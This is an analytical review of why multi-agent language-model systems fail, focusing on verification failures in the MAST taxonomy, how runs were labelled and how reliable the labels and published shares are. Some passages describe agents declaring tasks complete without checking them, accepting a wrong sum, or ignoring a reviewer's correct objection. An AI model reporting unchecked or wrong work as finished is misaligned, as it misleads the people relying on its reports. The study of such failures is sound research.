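# Verification failures in studies of why multi-agent language-model systems fail

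## Multi-agent systems, their traces and the points where checking can fail

In research on large language models (programs that write text in reply to text, such as the one behind ChatGPT), a multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task by sending each other messages. Developers have built such systems to write software, repair bugs, browse the web and solve mathematics problems, but many runs fail. Since 2024 researchers have read the logs of failed runs to find out why, and have repeatedly found problems with checking. In some runs the agents stop before they have finished, no agent tests the work, or the test is too easy to expose the fault. Sometimes one agent raises a correct objection and the others carry on as before.

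*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies 1,642 logs from failed and successful runs. It describes an agent as having a prompt that sets its starting state, a running record of its conversation, and the ability to act on its surroundings, for example by running code. A multi-agent system is a collection of agents that interact under some form of orchestration. Developers divide work this way because a large task breaks down into smaller ones, agents can work in parallel, and each agent needs to read only the part of the record that concerns it.

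### A simulated software company

ChatDev, a framework for writing software (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is a convenient example because its agents have familiar job titles. A user types a request, such as "Write me a two-player chess game playable in the terminal", one of the tasks that Cemri and colleagues gave it. Agents acting as a chief executive officer (CEO), a chief technology officer (CTO), a programmer, a reviewer and a tester then produce the program among themselves.

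In the original experiments a single language model, ChatGPT-3.5, played all of these parts. The agents differ in their **role**, a passage in the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. ChatDev's prompt for the programmer mentions wide experience of programming languages, while the reviewer's mentions assessing source code, fixing bugs and proposing improvements. Most of the remaining text is the same in both, so the reviewer has no more information about chess, or about correct code, than the programmer does. Still, when Qian and colleagues removed the roles, the share of programs that compiled and ran directly fell from 88% to 58%, and the reviewer's comments became more general. Because they removed every role at once, the result does not isolate the reviewer's contribution.

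The **workflow** is the order in which the agents work and the rules for passing work on. ChatDev's workflow has three phases: design, coding and testing. In the coding phase, agents write the program and then complete it. The testing phase consists of code review, in which the reviewer reads the program without running it, and system testing, in which the tester runs it and works from the error messages. Two agents handle each of these subtasks, one giving instructions and the other responding with solutions until they agree. Only the agreed solution goes to the next phase, without the discussion behind it. This keeps the agents from having too much text to process, but it also means that the reviewer receives code without the arguments that led to it.

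A **trace** is the full log of one run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The traces that Cemri and colleagues first examined averaged more than 15,000 lines. Analysts need the trace to find out why a run failed, because the finished product shows only that something went wrong. A broken chess program looks the same whether the tester never ran it or the programmer ignored the tester's report. Cemri and colleagues left the commercial agent Manus out of their main dataset because they had no access to its full traces, although they could see that it completed 60% of one set of programming tasks.

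### The failure taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues drew up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from the traces they read. It lists 14 failure modes, and an annotator marks each one as present or absent in a trace. A language model labelled all the traces, and human experts also labelled some. A failure mode is a kind of fault, and a run with a fault can still succeed. Cemri and colleagues count a run as failed only when the system does not achieve the objectives of its task.

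The modes fall into three categories:

- *System design issues* (five modes). Agents disobey the task, disobey their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or do not recognise when to stop.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* (six modes). Agents restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift away from the task, withhold information, ignore another agent's input or act against their own reasoning.
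- *Task verification* (three modes). The team ends its work too early, checks nothing or too little, or checks wrongly.

The category names vary somewhat between papers. *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring multi-agent systems, calls the first category "Specification Issues" and the third "Verification or Termination Deficiencies".

### One task, five steps

The chess request shows where checking enters a run and what can go wrong at each point.

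*An agent produces the work.* Suppose the programmer delivers a game in which bishops can jump over other pieces. Under MAST, this production error would count as disobeying the task specification. Checking matters from this point on because the team can still find the error.

*Someone decides whether to check, and how much.* In ChatDev, review and testing always follow coding, so the workflow settles whether to check. In a looser system, an agent has to decide to do it. Skipping the check, or covering only part of what matters, is mode 3.2, **no or incomplete verification**, which Cemri and colleagues define as omitting all or part of the "proper checking or confirmation of task outcomes or system outputs". This can happen even when a review phase is compulsory. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program from ChatDev that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but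 no agent had compared it with the rules of chess, and it contained bugs that made it unusable.

The comments from ChatDev's checkers help explain such a case. Qian and colleagues found that the most common subject of code review was an unimplemented method (34.85% of discussions) and the most common error in system testing was a missing module (45.76%). Both problems concern whether the program is complete enough to run, so a chess game can be free of both and still allow illegal bishop moves.

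*The checker reaches a verdict.* A completed check can still give the wrong answer. Cemri and colleagues call this mode 3.3, **incorrect verification**, and define it as "failure to adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions during the iterations". Read literally, this definition overlaps with mode 3.2, because an inadequate check is often an incomplete one. The names suggest a clearer division, with 3.2 covering missing or partial checks and 3.3 covering checks that the team makes but gets wrong. The published examples do not always follow that division. In one, the system MetaGPT produced another chess program, and the tests left out the restrictions on how pieces other than pawns may move. Cemri and colleagues labelled that run 3.3, although the gap in the tests looks much like the gap in ChatDev's review.

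*The other agents may or may not act on the verdict.* Suppose the reviewer does notice the bishops and reports them. The programmer may correct the code, or may acknowledge the comment and return the same program. The second outcome is mode 2.5, **ignored other agent's input**, defined as "disregarding or failing to adequately consider input or recommendations" from other agents, which can lead to poor decisions or missed chances to collaborate. ChatDev's stopping rule makes this failure hard to notice from inside the run. A subtask closes after two modifications that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation. The rule doesn't distinguish between code that is unchanged because the reviewer has no more criticism and code that is unchanged because the programmer ignored the criticism.

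Agents can end a run too early or fail to end it when they should. Mode 3.1, **premature termination**, means closing a conversation or task "before all necessary information has been exchanged or objectives have been met". In mode 1.5, **unaware of termination conditions**, the agents lack "recognition or understanding of the criteria that should trigger" the end of their exchange, so they may continue needlessly. In one mathematics run, each time an agent correctly explained that the problem lacked the information needed to solve it, its partner told it to keep solving.

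Early stopping can also be classified as a different type of failure. Cemri and colleagues saw ChatDev's chief product officer agent end discussions with the CEO agent before the two had dealt with all the constraints. They gave this as an example of an agent disobeying its role, because it had ended the conversation without the CEO's agreement.

MAST's verification category does not include every failure related to checking and stopping. MAST classifies ignored input as inter-agent misalignment and unawareness of termination conditions as a system design failure. Counting only the verification category therefore leaves out a run in which the programmer ignored a correct reviewer, unless the annotator also found another fault in the checking. It also leaves out a run that continued long after the answer was ready.

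### The seven systems

The traces come from seven open-source systems. They differ in whether any agent has checking as its job.

| System | How it works | Dedicated verifier | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | A simulated software company in which pairs of agents talk their way through design, coding and testing | Yes: reviewer and tester | 330 |
| MetaGPT | A simulated software company run as an assembly line, with documents in place of dialogue | Yes: quality assurance engineer | 430 |
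| HyperAgent | A planner directs agents that search, edit and run existing code in order to repair it | Yes, in effect: an executor that runs tests | 30 |
| AppWorld | A supervisor directs one agent for each of several simulated everyday apps, such as email or a music player | No | 30 |
| AG2 | A toolkit for building agent teams; here mainly a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems with Python | No | 597 |
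| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs four agents that browse the web, read files, write code and execute it | No | 195 |
| OpenManus | A general-purpose assistant inspired by the commercial agent Manus | None named | 30 |

AppWorld is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and Cemri and colleagues built the team of agents for it themselves. ChatDev and MetaGPT together supply 46% of the traces and AG2 another 36%, so totals for the whole dataset mostly describe simulated software companies and agents solving mathematics problems.

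A "yes" in the table covers quite different arrangements. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) have a quality assurance engineer agent write test cases, and this agent comes after the engineer agent in the workflow. They found that their first version overlooked errors during review, so they had the engineer agent write and run unit tests (short programs that each test one part of the code), with at most three retries. The agent that writes the code therefore does part of the checking. Cemri and colleagues describe MetaGPT more simply, as a system whose agents include a coder and a verifier.

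In HyperAgent (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the executor reproduces the reported bug and runs tests on the repair, but the planner decides what happens next. A small language model summarizes the logs of the executor and the other subordinate agents for the planner, and a test result can be lost in that summary. The planner continues until it considers the task complete or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Phan and colleagues consider a weaker, faster model sufficient for the executor because they see its work as more straightforward than planning or editing. That is debatable, at least where someone still has to work out what the tests should cover.

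In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) describe a system whose orchestrator plans the work, checks it and decides when to stop. At every step, the orchestrator answers five questions: whether the team has fully satisfied the request, whether it is going in circles, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what instruction that agent should receive. The run ends if the orchestrator judges the request satisfied. It can also end at a limit on time or attempts, in which case the orchestrator may report its best guess. The design has no separate checker to correct the orchestrator if it misreads the state of the work.

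*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy for agents that each keep private records, points out that the seven systems behind MAST all have agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. This limits how far MAST applies, because some of its failure modes, such as an unexpected restart of the conversation, depend on that arrangement.

The language models behind the traces date from 2023 to early 2025. They include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with two open models for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates from 41% to 86.7% with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They warn against using these rates to compare the systems directly, because each system was tested on its own tasks. HyperAgent had to repair real bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, while Magentic-One answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark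 that calls for web browsing, data analysis and coding. ChatDev, MetaGPT and OpenManus wrote small programs such as tic-tac-toe and Sudoku. Cemri and colleagues chose fairly easy programs with plenty of solutions online, so that failures would reflect how the agents worked together more than how difficult the task was.

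## How failed runs are labelled and how reliable the labels are

For the MAST dataset, Cemri and colleagues first had experts read traces without any list of failures. Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the resulting list in the same way, and repeated the test on systems not used to create the list. A language model then labelled the full collection. The human work was thorough but covered few traces, so the published frequencies depend largely on the language model's labels.

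### Reading without preset categories

Cemri and colleagues collected just over 150 traces from five systems: HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT. They chose systems that differ in purpose and organisation, and gave each one the kind of task it was built for. They read the traces using grounded theory, a social-science method in which researchers build categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis.

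Six experts annotated the logs. They marked passages, gave each one a short description (a "code") and wrote a memo about it. They compared each new code with the existing ones and continued until they learned nothing new from further logs. They then grouped related codes into failure modes.

This method can find failures nobody expected, but it is slow. Each annotator spent more than 20 hours reading traces. At 20 hours each, six annotators would have about 48 minutes per trace if no two of them read the same one. The logs average more than 15,000 lines, so the annotators probably skimmed much of the text. Skimming is a particular problem for finding verification failures, because a check that no agent made leaves nothing in the log to notice, unlike an error message.

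### Three annotators, five traces at a time

Three annotators independently labelled the same five traces to test whether the draft list was clear. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This means the experts often marked different failures in the same trace, even though they were using the same list.

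The three then discussed the five traces until they agreed on every label, revising the list as they went by changing definitions and by splitting, merging, adding and removing modes. A diagram that Cemri and colleagues published in March 2025, when the taxonomy was still called MASFT, seems to show an earlier draft. It has 15 modes, including "Weak Verification" (3.2) and "No or Incorrect Verification" (3.3). In the final list, a lack of verification falls under 3.2 instead of 3.3. The two modes were evidently hard to separate, which may explain why the published examples do not always follow the distinction.

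Using the new definitions, the annotators labelled five fresh traces, one from each system, and reached a kappa of 0.92. They reached 0.84 on another five. Fresh traces were essential because high agreement on the original five could have come only from the annotators remembering their discussion. Settling the disagreements took about ten hours in total.

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces. The three rounds average 0.67, but the last two average 0.88, so the reported figure seems to describe only the ten traces that came after the rewriting. That is a fair way to assess the finished list, although ten traces is a small sample.

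Other teams may find the labels harder to apply, because these three annotators had spent hours agreeing on what each definition meant, while a newcomer has only the written text. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators reached an agreement of 0.62 on the main category of each failure, even with just four categories derived from MAST. This was measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

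A further test used two systems whose traces the experts had not read when they drew up the taxonomy: Magentic-One on GAIA, and OpenManus on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 without further changes to the taxonomy. This is good evidence that the definitions carry over to other kinds of system. It does not show that the taxonomy is complete, because annotators can agree about its 14 modes even if it omits others.

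### What kappa measures

Most failure modes are absent from most traces. Two annotators who almost always write "absent" will therefore agree almost all the time, even if neither of them reads the log. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each marked "present" just as often but at random. The result is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved.

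Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in software made up of many small services, two reviewers each accepted or rejected 180 failure-mode labels. They gave the same verdict on 97.2% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. These two figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 94% of the labels by chance, because they accepted nearly all of them.

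### The LLM annotator

For the full collection, Cemri and colleagues used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained the definitions of the failure modes. They tried the prompt with and without worked examples, and compared the results with the experts' labels:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.833 | 0.77 |

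Accuracy is the share of labels on which the model and the experts agree. Recall is the share of failures the experts marked that the model marked too. Precision is the share of the model's marks that the experts confirm. Including examples helped considerably, and Cemri and colleagues adopted that version. Labelling costs $1.80 per trace on average, ranging from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus.

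Whether an accuracy of 94% is good depends on how many of the labels are "present". Cemri and colleagues do not give that number beside the accuracy figures, but readers can calculate it from them.

Let *q* be the share of labels that the experts mark as present.

- The model misses 23% of these, which is 0.23*q*.
- It finds the other 0.77*q*. Since these make up 83.3% of its marks, it makes 0.77*q* / 0.833 = 0.924*q* marks in total, and 0.154*q* of them are wrong.
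- Its errors therefore add up to 0.23*q* + 0.154*q* = 0.384*q*.
- An accuracy of 0.94 means that errors are 0.06 of all labels, so *q* = 0.06 / 0.384, or about 0.156.

About 16% of the labels are positive. For 1,000 labels, that gives:

| | Experts: present | Experts: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Model: absent | 36 | 820 | 856 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

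A program that always gave the label "absent" would be right 844 times, for an accuracy of 84% but a kappa of zero.

For the model, chance agreement is the probability that both sides say "present" plus the probability that both say "absent", which is 0.156 × 0.144 + 0.844 × 0.856, or about 0.745. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.77, which matches the published value. This calculation assumes that Cemri and colleagues pooled all the labels before computing their scores. The figures for the prompt without examples support that assumption, because they also imply that about 16% of labels are positive and reproduce the published kappa of 0.58.

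One in six of the model's marks is wrong, and the model misses almost one in four of the failures that the experts found. With 14 labels per trace, this comes to nearly one wrong label per trace on average. The totals are more accurate because false marks partly offset missed ones. The model reports 144 failures where the experts report 156, an undercount of about 8%. The labels are therefore more reliable for counting failures over hundreds of runs than for finding out why one particular run failed, where they are not enough on their own.

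Even the totals are reliable only if the errors are spread evenly across the 14 modes. If the model overlooks missing checks more often than it overlooks repeated steps, verification failures will look rarer than they are. The published scores cover all modes together, so readers can't use them to detect this bias.

### How much human labelling supports the annotator

The LLM annotator's scores come from very few traces, and the exact number is unclear. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues write that they compared the model with the experts on ten traces, but in the method section they write that they used the third round of the agreement study, which had five.

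At the rate worked out above, about 11 of the 70 labels in five traces would be positive, or about 22 of the 140 labels in ten traces. The three verification modes account for only 15 of the labels in five traces, or 30 in ten. If these modes are about as common as the others, the whole test included roughly two to five verification failures. A different verdict on just one of them would change the model's recall on verification failures by 20 to 50 percentage points, so the test is too small to measure how well the model recognises them.

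The later, larger dataset includes more human labels, but the published counts are hard to reconcile. Cemri and colleagues describe a released set of 21 traces, each labelled by three people, but their data table lists 30 traces from each of the seven systems as human-annotated, or 210 in total. Part of the difference may come from the original reading, in which experts read more than 150 traces. But that reading took place before the list of failure modes was final, and it included no traces from Magentic-One or OpenManus. Only the 21 traces, about 1.3% of the collection, can be used to compare the model's labels with those of several people applying the final list.

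The test traces also don't represent the whole collection. About 400 of the 1,642 traces come from ChatDev and MetaGPT running on the open models Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, and Cemri and colleagues published the annotator's scores before they reported on these runs. In the 100 traces from ChatDev with CodeLlama, the annotator marked an average of eight of the 14 failure modes, so 57% of the labels are positive, compared with about 16% in the test. CodeLlama is a small model, and its runs may really have failed in that many ways. Or the annotator may mark extra modes once a trace looks bad. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because each failure mode was absent from most of its traces.

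### Modes that resemble each other

Cemri and colleagues also examined how often failure modes occur together. Correlations between the three broad categories are low, from 0.17 to 0.32, which suggests that the categories capture different problems. Correlations between individual modes reach 0.63. They warn that an automated annotator may confuse modes that have similar symptoms but different causes.

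A correlation of this size may mean that the two faults tend to occur together, as when a team of agents that can't detect when to stop also repeats its steps, or that the annotator can't tell them apart and marks both to be safe.

A reasonable annotator could assign any or all of three failure modes to the sample trace in the software package that Cemri and colleagues released with the taxonomy. In the trace, one agent asks for the sum of 1 and 1, another answers 3, and the first thanks it and declares the task complete. Neither agent checked the sum, which suggests mode 3.2 (no or incomplete verification). The first agent accepted a wrong answer, which fits mode 3.3 (incorrect verification), defined as a failure to "adequately validate" crucial information. The conversation also ended before the agents had met their objective, which is mode 3.1 (premature termination).

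The wording of the definitions contributes to this. Mode 3.2 depends on what counts as "proper" checking, and 3.3 and 2.5 (ignored other agent's input) both say "adequately", so the annotator has to decide how much checking, or how much attention to another agent's input, would have been enough. Step repetition requires less interpretation because the repeated step appears in the log.

Annotators can agree closely when the categories are more concrete. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 cases into seven root-cause categories and disagreed on only one case, for a kappa of 0.957. The study attributes this to defining the categories by concrete, observable behaviour. The cases concerned mistakes by automated judges of phone-operating agents, so MAST should not be held to the same figure. Its verification modes might still be improved in the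 same way, for example by asking whether any agent ran the program, or whether any compared the result with each requirement in the task.

### Language models that disagree with each other

Cemri and colleagues report scores for one model as annotator. Another model might have labelled the same runs differently, and a comparison from January 2026 gives some reason to expect this. In *MAESTRO*, a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b to classify the outcomes of runs. All three models received the system's final response, the correct answer and the same definitions of the failure types.

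The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but differed much more on what kind of failure had occurred. In one run, the system returned an apology saying that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. gpt-oss-120b labelled this an "empty prediction" because the system had given no answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact or entity.

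Ma and colleagues give no agreement coefficient, so it is hard to tell how serious the disagreement was overall. Unlike in MAST's test, they used their own categories, such as missing output, wrong facts and timeouts, and their judges did not have the full trace, where most evidence about checking would be found. The judges might have agreed more if they had seen more evidence, but deciding whether an answer is empty or wrong looks easier than deciding whether a review in the middle of a 15,000-line log was adequate.

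Their work also illustrates what a judge can miss without information collected during the run. A team may enter a review loop, repeatedly producing the correct answer but never submitting it. Software monitoring the run would record a failure because the task did not finish, but a judge reading the record afterwards may see the correct answer and count the run as a success. This kind of error is especially likely in labels for stopping failures.

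Agreement between models can also be misleading, because related models may share a bias. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked models to name the step at which a run went wrong, rather than the type of failure. Its four main judges all chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. Two judges from the GPT-6 family agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. The study concludes that the four judges amount to two lineages with different biases, one toward early steps and the other toward late steps or naming no step. Some of the disagreement also came from inconsistency within models, since GPT-5.5 and o3 usually did not name the same step every time when asked about the same run three times.

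For MAST, running o1 again or adding a closely related model would therefore be a weak test. Even agreement among unrelated models would show only that they apply the labels consistently, not that the labels are correct. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. Testing correctness requires human labels or other evidence of what happened in the run.

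### Later uses of the taxonomy

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, applied MAST's 14 modes to failed runs and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label, the one that best describes each failure. It compares this with the 94% accuracy of MAST's original annotator, but the two percentages measure different things. The 94% comes from yes-or-no decisions, most of which have the easy answer "absent". Choosing the same label out of 14 is harder. If all the labels were equally common, two annotators choosing at random would match only about 7% of the time. The 87.5% may therefore reflect better agreement than the 94%.

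Annotators who assign a primary label must rank faults that may have worked together. If a reviewer agent overlooks a bug and the team then stops early, the main count leaves out one of those failures. MAST's yes-or-no labels record both, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise treats each run as having several errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to an independent second reading. Claude, a model from Anthropic, completed records for 96 runs, with a separate instance reading each trace in full before writing anything. Only eight runs came from a collection abbreviated as MAD, which appears to be the MAST dataset, and these were mostly short. One of the eight had a correct final answer and only a procedural fault. For the 95 runs that had really failed, Claude rated its confidence as high on 38, medium on 55 and low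 on two. These records cannot establish how accurate the original labels are, because they cover so few MAST traces and the reader was another language model.

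## How much of the recorded failure is verification failure

Verification failures make up between a fifth and a third of the failure labels in the MAST data. Cemri and colleagues have published three versions of their paper, each with a different figure:

| Version | Traces | Systems | Verification share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (March 2025) | 151 | 5 | 31.4% |
| Second | about 200 | 7 | 21.3% |
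| Third (October 2025) | 1,642 | 7 | 23.5% |

In the third version, premature termination accounts for 6.2% of the labels, no or incomplete verification for 8.2% and incorrect verification for 9.1%.

### Shares of labels and shares of runs

The percentages for the 14 failure modes add up to about 100, so they are shares of all the labels the annotator assigned, not of failed runs. One run can have several labels, and some labels belong to runs that succeeded, so the 23.5% figure does not mean that poor checking made about a quarter of the runs fail.

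The percentages in the first version are all consistent with a total of 382 labels, about 2.5 per trace, of which 120 are for verification. A trace can have at most three verification labels, so those 120 labels must come from between 40 and 120 traces. So between 26% and 79% of the traces contained a verification failure, and the published percentages do not allow a closer estimate.

The fall from 31.4% to 21.3% is also hard to interpret. The second version added two systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, whose runs may have had relatively few verification failures. A change in the labelling may also explain part of the fall. The percentages in the second version fit a total of 601 labels, with only one for ignored input and three for disobeying a role, while every mode in the first version had at least six. Adding traces can only increase these counts, so Cemri and colleagues must have relabelled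 or replaced some of the original traces.

### How the mix of runs affects the share

The pooled figure depends heavily on which runs were collected, and more than four-fifths of them come from ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2. Incorrect verification was one of HyperAgent's two dominant failure modes in the second version of the paper, and AppWorld's agents often stopped too early. But each of these two systems has only 30 traces, so neither can affect the pooled figure much.

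A weak language model, by contrast, has a large influence. CodeLlama-7b produced 200 of the traces, or 12%, and these have 1,381 labels in total. Cemri and colleagues do not give the total number of labels in the third version. If the remaining traces average between 2.2 and 3.1 labels, as AG2's do on different benchmarks, the dataset has roughly 4,600 to 5,800 labels. CodeLlama's traces would then account for 24% to 30% of the labels, at least twice their share of the traces.

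The published counts for the two open models allow a closer look. Each row of this table covers 100 traces:

| System and model | All labels | Verification labels | Verification labels per trace | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | 293 | 29 | 0.29 | 10% |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | 213 | 130 | 1.30 | 61% |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 801 | 161 | 1.61 | 20% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 580 | 137 | 1.37 | 24% |

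MetaGPT's runs had about as many verification failures per trace with Qwen2.5-Coder (1.30) as with CodeLlama (1.37). But these failures made up 61% of the labels with Qwen2.5-Coder and only 24% with CodeLlama, because CodeLlama's runs had 443 labels for other faults, compared with 83 for Qwen2.5-Coder's. A low verification share can therefore mean that other faults were common, even if verification failed just as often.

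Cemri and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks. GPT-4o had far fewer system design and inter-agent failures but only slightly fewer verification failures, so verification made up a larger share of its failures. If newer models follow instructions and coordinate better, the verification share could rise even if their checking is no worse. The number of verification failures per run is therefore a better measure for comparing systems or models.

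For AG2, Cemri and colleagues report such rates on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Verification labels per trace | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | School mathematics | 0.37 | 17% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 0.60 | 22% |
| OlympiadBench | Competition problems | 0.67 | 22% |

The rate is about 80% higher on the competition problems than on school mathematics. One plausible reason is that the agents produce more wrong answers on harder problems, and so have more chances to accept one.

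Inconsistencies in the paper make this comparison less reliable. The table of rates lists GPT-4o as the model for all three benchmarks, but the models listed in the paper's data table don't match, so a change of model may explain part of the difference. Cemri and colleagues also write that inter-agent failures were much less common on GSM, but their table shows GSM with the highest rate of the three, at 1.33 per trace.

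### Where the category ends

The share also depends on which failure modes count as verification. Moving the borders of MAST's category changes the result considerably:

| Failure modes counted | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks only (3.2 and 3.3) | 13.5% | 17.3% |
| The above and premature termination (3.1), which is MAST's category | 21.3% | 23.5% |
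| The above and ignored input (2.5) | 21.5% | 25.4% |
| The above and unaware of termination conditions (1.5) | 31.3% | 37.8% |

The first row is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether the checks themselves are good enough. The last row covers everything that can go wrong between producing the work and ending the run at the right moment. It is too broad to measure missed errors, because mode 1.5 includes agents that keep talking after they have a correct answer. This mode makes up 12.4% of the labels in the third version, more than any of the three verification modes.

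The definition of verification failure matters even more for some systems. In ChatDev's runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, the annotator marked 94 of the 100 traces with the failure mode "unaware of termination conditions". Verification accounts for 10% of the labels in these runs under MAST's definition and 43% under the broadest one.

Adding ignored input makes little difference, and the few recorded cases may come mostly from weak models. Ignored input accounts for 1.9% of the labels in the third version, or about 87 to 110 of an estimated 4,600 to 5,800. The 400 traces from the two open models contain 96 such labels, 82 of them from CodeLlama's runs, so nearly all the cases could come from these traces. Ignored input may be rare with stronger models, or the annotator may often miss it.

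The published share of verification failures also depends partly on how errors that start early in a run and get past the checker are classified. If the programmer misreads the request and the reviewer does not notice, both have contributed to the faulty program. In the second version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues explain that MAST classifies such a failure by its origin, "not merely as a verification failure". In the first version, they consider the opposite view, that a perfect verifier would detect every failure, so every failure could be blamed on verification and the share would be 100%. They reject it because poor specifications, weak design and bad communication also contribute.

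Three of MAST's 14 modes concern verification, so the category would receive 21.4% of the labels if they were spread evenly across modes. Its shares in the second and third versions are close to that figure, so a typical verification mode is about as common as a typical mode elsewhere in the taxonomy. Some other faults are much more common. In the second version, step repetition alone accounts for 17.1% of the labels, more than missing, incomplete and incorrect checks combined. The pooled data are evidence that verification failures are frequent, but not that they are the main problem.

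### Counts from other studies

The best independent support comes from a study that predates MAST. In November 2024, Fourney and colleagues analysed the logs of their system Magentic-One on validation tasks from three benchmarks: GAIA, AssistantBench, which asks time-consuming questions about real websites, and WebArena, which sets tasks on simulated websites. The three validation sets contain 620 tasks.

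GPT-4o first condensed each log into a post-mortem that named the root cause of the failure and any contributing factors. It then invented a few short codes for each post-mortem and merged similar codes over repeated rounds. Fourney and colleagues used a random sample of 200 logs to develop the list of codes, then applied it to the full set.

The second most common code was "insufficient-verification-steps", for tasks that the agents marked complete without thoroughly checking the data or the result. It appeared on all three benchmarks. In MAST's terms, it covers much of mode 3.2 and probably some of mode 3.1. The code is useful evidence because nobody had given GPT-4o a verification category.

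The most common code covered persistent inefficient actions, such as repeating a failed web search without changing the query, and the third most common covered inefficient website navigation. The two studies' rankings are not directly comparable, because Cemri and colleagues deliberately left inefficiency out of MAST. MAST therefore has no mode for the waste in one of their examples, where two agents fetched ten songs from a playlist one at a time although a single request would have been enough.

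Fourney and colleagues show the frequencies only in a chart, so their study gives a rank but not an exact share. The same language model wrote the post-mortems, invented the codes and applied them. Some of the logs may come from successful runs, since the analysis was meant to find any opportunity for improvement. The study supports the claim that weak checking is common in Magentic-One, but it cannot confirm a figure such as 23.5%.

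*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) appears to confirm the pattern on a larger scale. It tested whether the kinds of failure depend on a team's topology, meaning how its agents pass information to each other. All three verification modes were more common than expected in centralized teams, where one agent directs the others. The overall association between topology and failure mode was statistically significant (χ² = 409.9, *p* = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰).

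This is not an independent count, however, because Liu and colleagues took 851 traces from the MAST dataset and kept the original labels. The traces come from only three systems, and each system has only one topology:

| System | Topology | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Layered: each stage passes its work to the next | 256 |
| Magentic-One | Centralized | 165 |
| MetaGPT | Shared message pool: all agents read from a common store | 430 |

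Magentic-One is therefore the only centralized system in this sample. The result shows that verification failures make up a larger share of its labels than of the other two systems' labels. It doesn't establish that topology causes the difference, because Magentic-One also works on different tasks and has no dedicated verifier. The *p*-value also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test treats labels as independent even though several can come from the same trace.

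The finding agrees with the earlier analysis of Magentic-One. GPT-4o, using codes it invented, and o1, using MAST's definitions, both found many verification problems in that system. But the result is surprising compared with MetaGPT's runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, in which 61% of the labels were for verification. Liu and colleagues pooled runs with different language models, which can hide such differences. The labels are also open to question because a newer model, gpt-5.4, often disagreed with them when it read the same traces.

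Liu and colleagues built 408 further traces by running the same program with four different topologies, to separate the effect of topology from that of the system. They report that the associations were broadly the same. But they had planted faults in most of these runs, so the traces do not show how often verification fails when no faults are planted.

*TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in agent logs, contains errors that arose naturally. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), it has 841 labelled errors in 148 traces, or 5.7 per trace. That is more than twice the density in the first version of MAST, partly because TRAIL's annotators marked errors at individual steps instead of giving each failure mode one label per run. Some of the traces come from Open Deep Research, a multi-agent system that answered GAIA questions, and the others come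 from a single agent that repaired software.

*TRAIL* sorts errors into three main areas (reasoning, planning and execution), so it neither supports nor contradicts the MAST figures. An agent that accepts a wrong answer has made a verification error in MAST's terms, but *TRAIL*'s annotators would probably have to record it as faulty reasoning or poor planning. To get a comparable share, someone would have to reread the errors and decide which of them involved checking.

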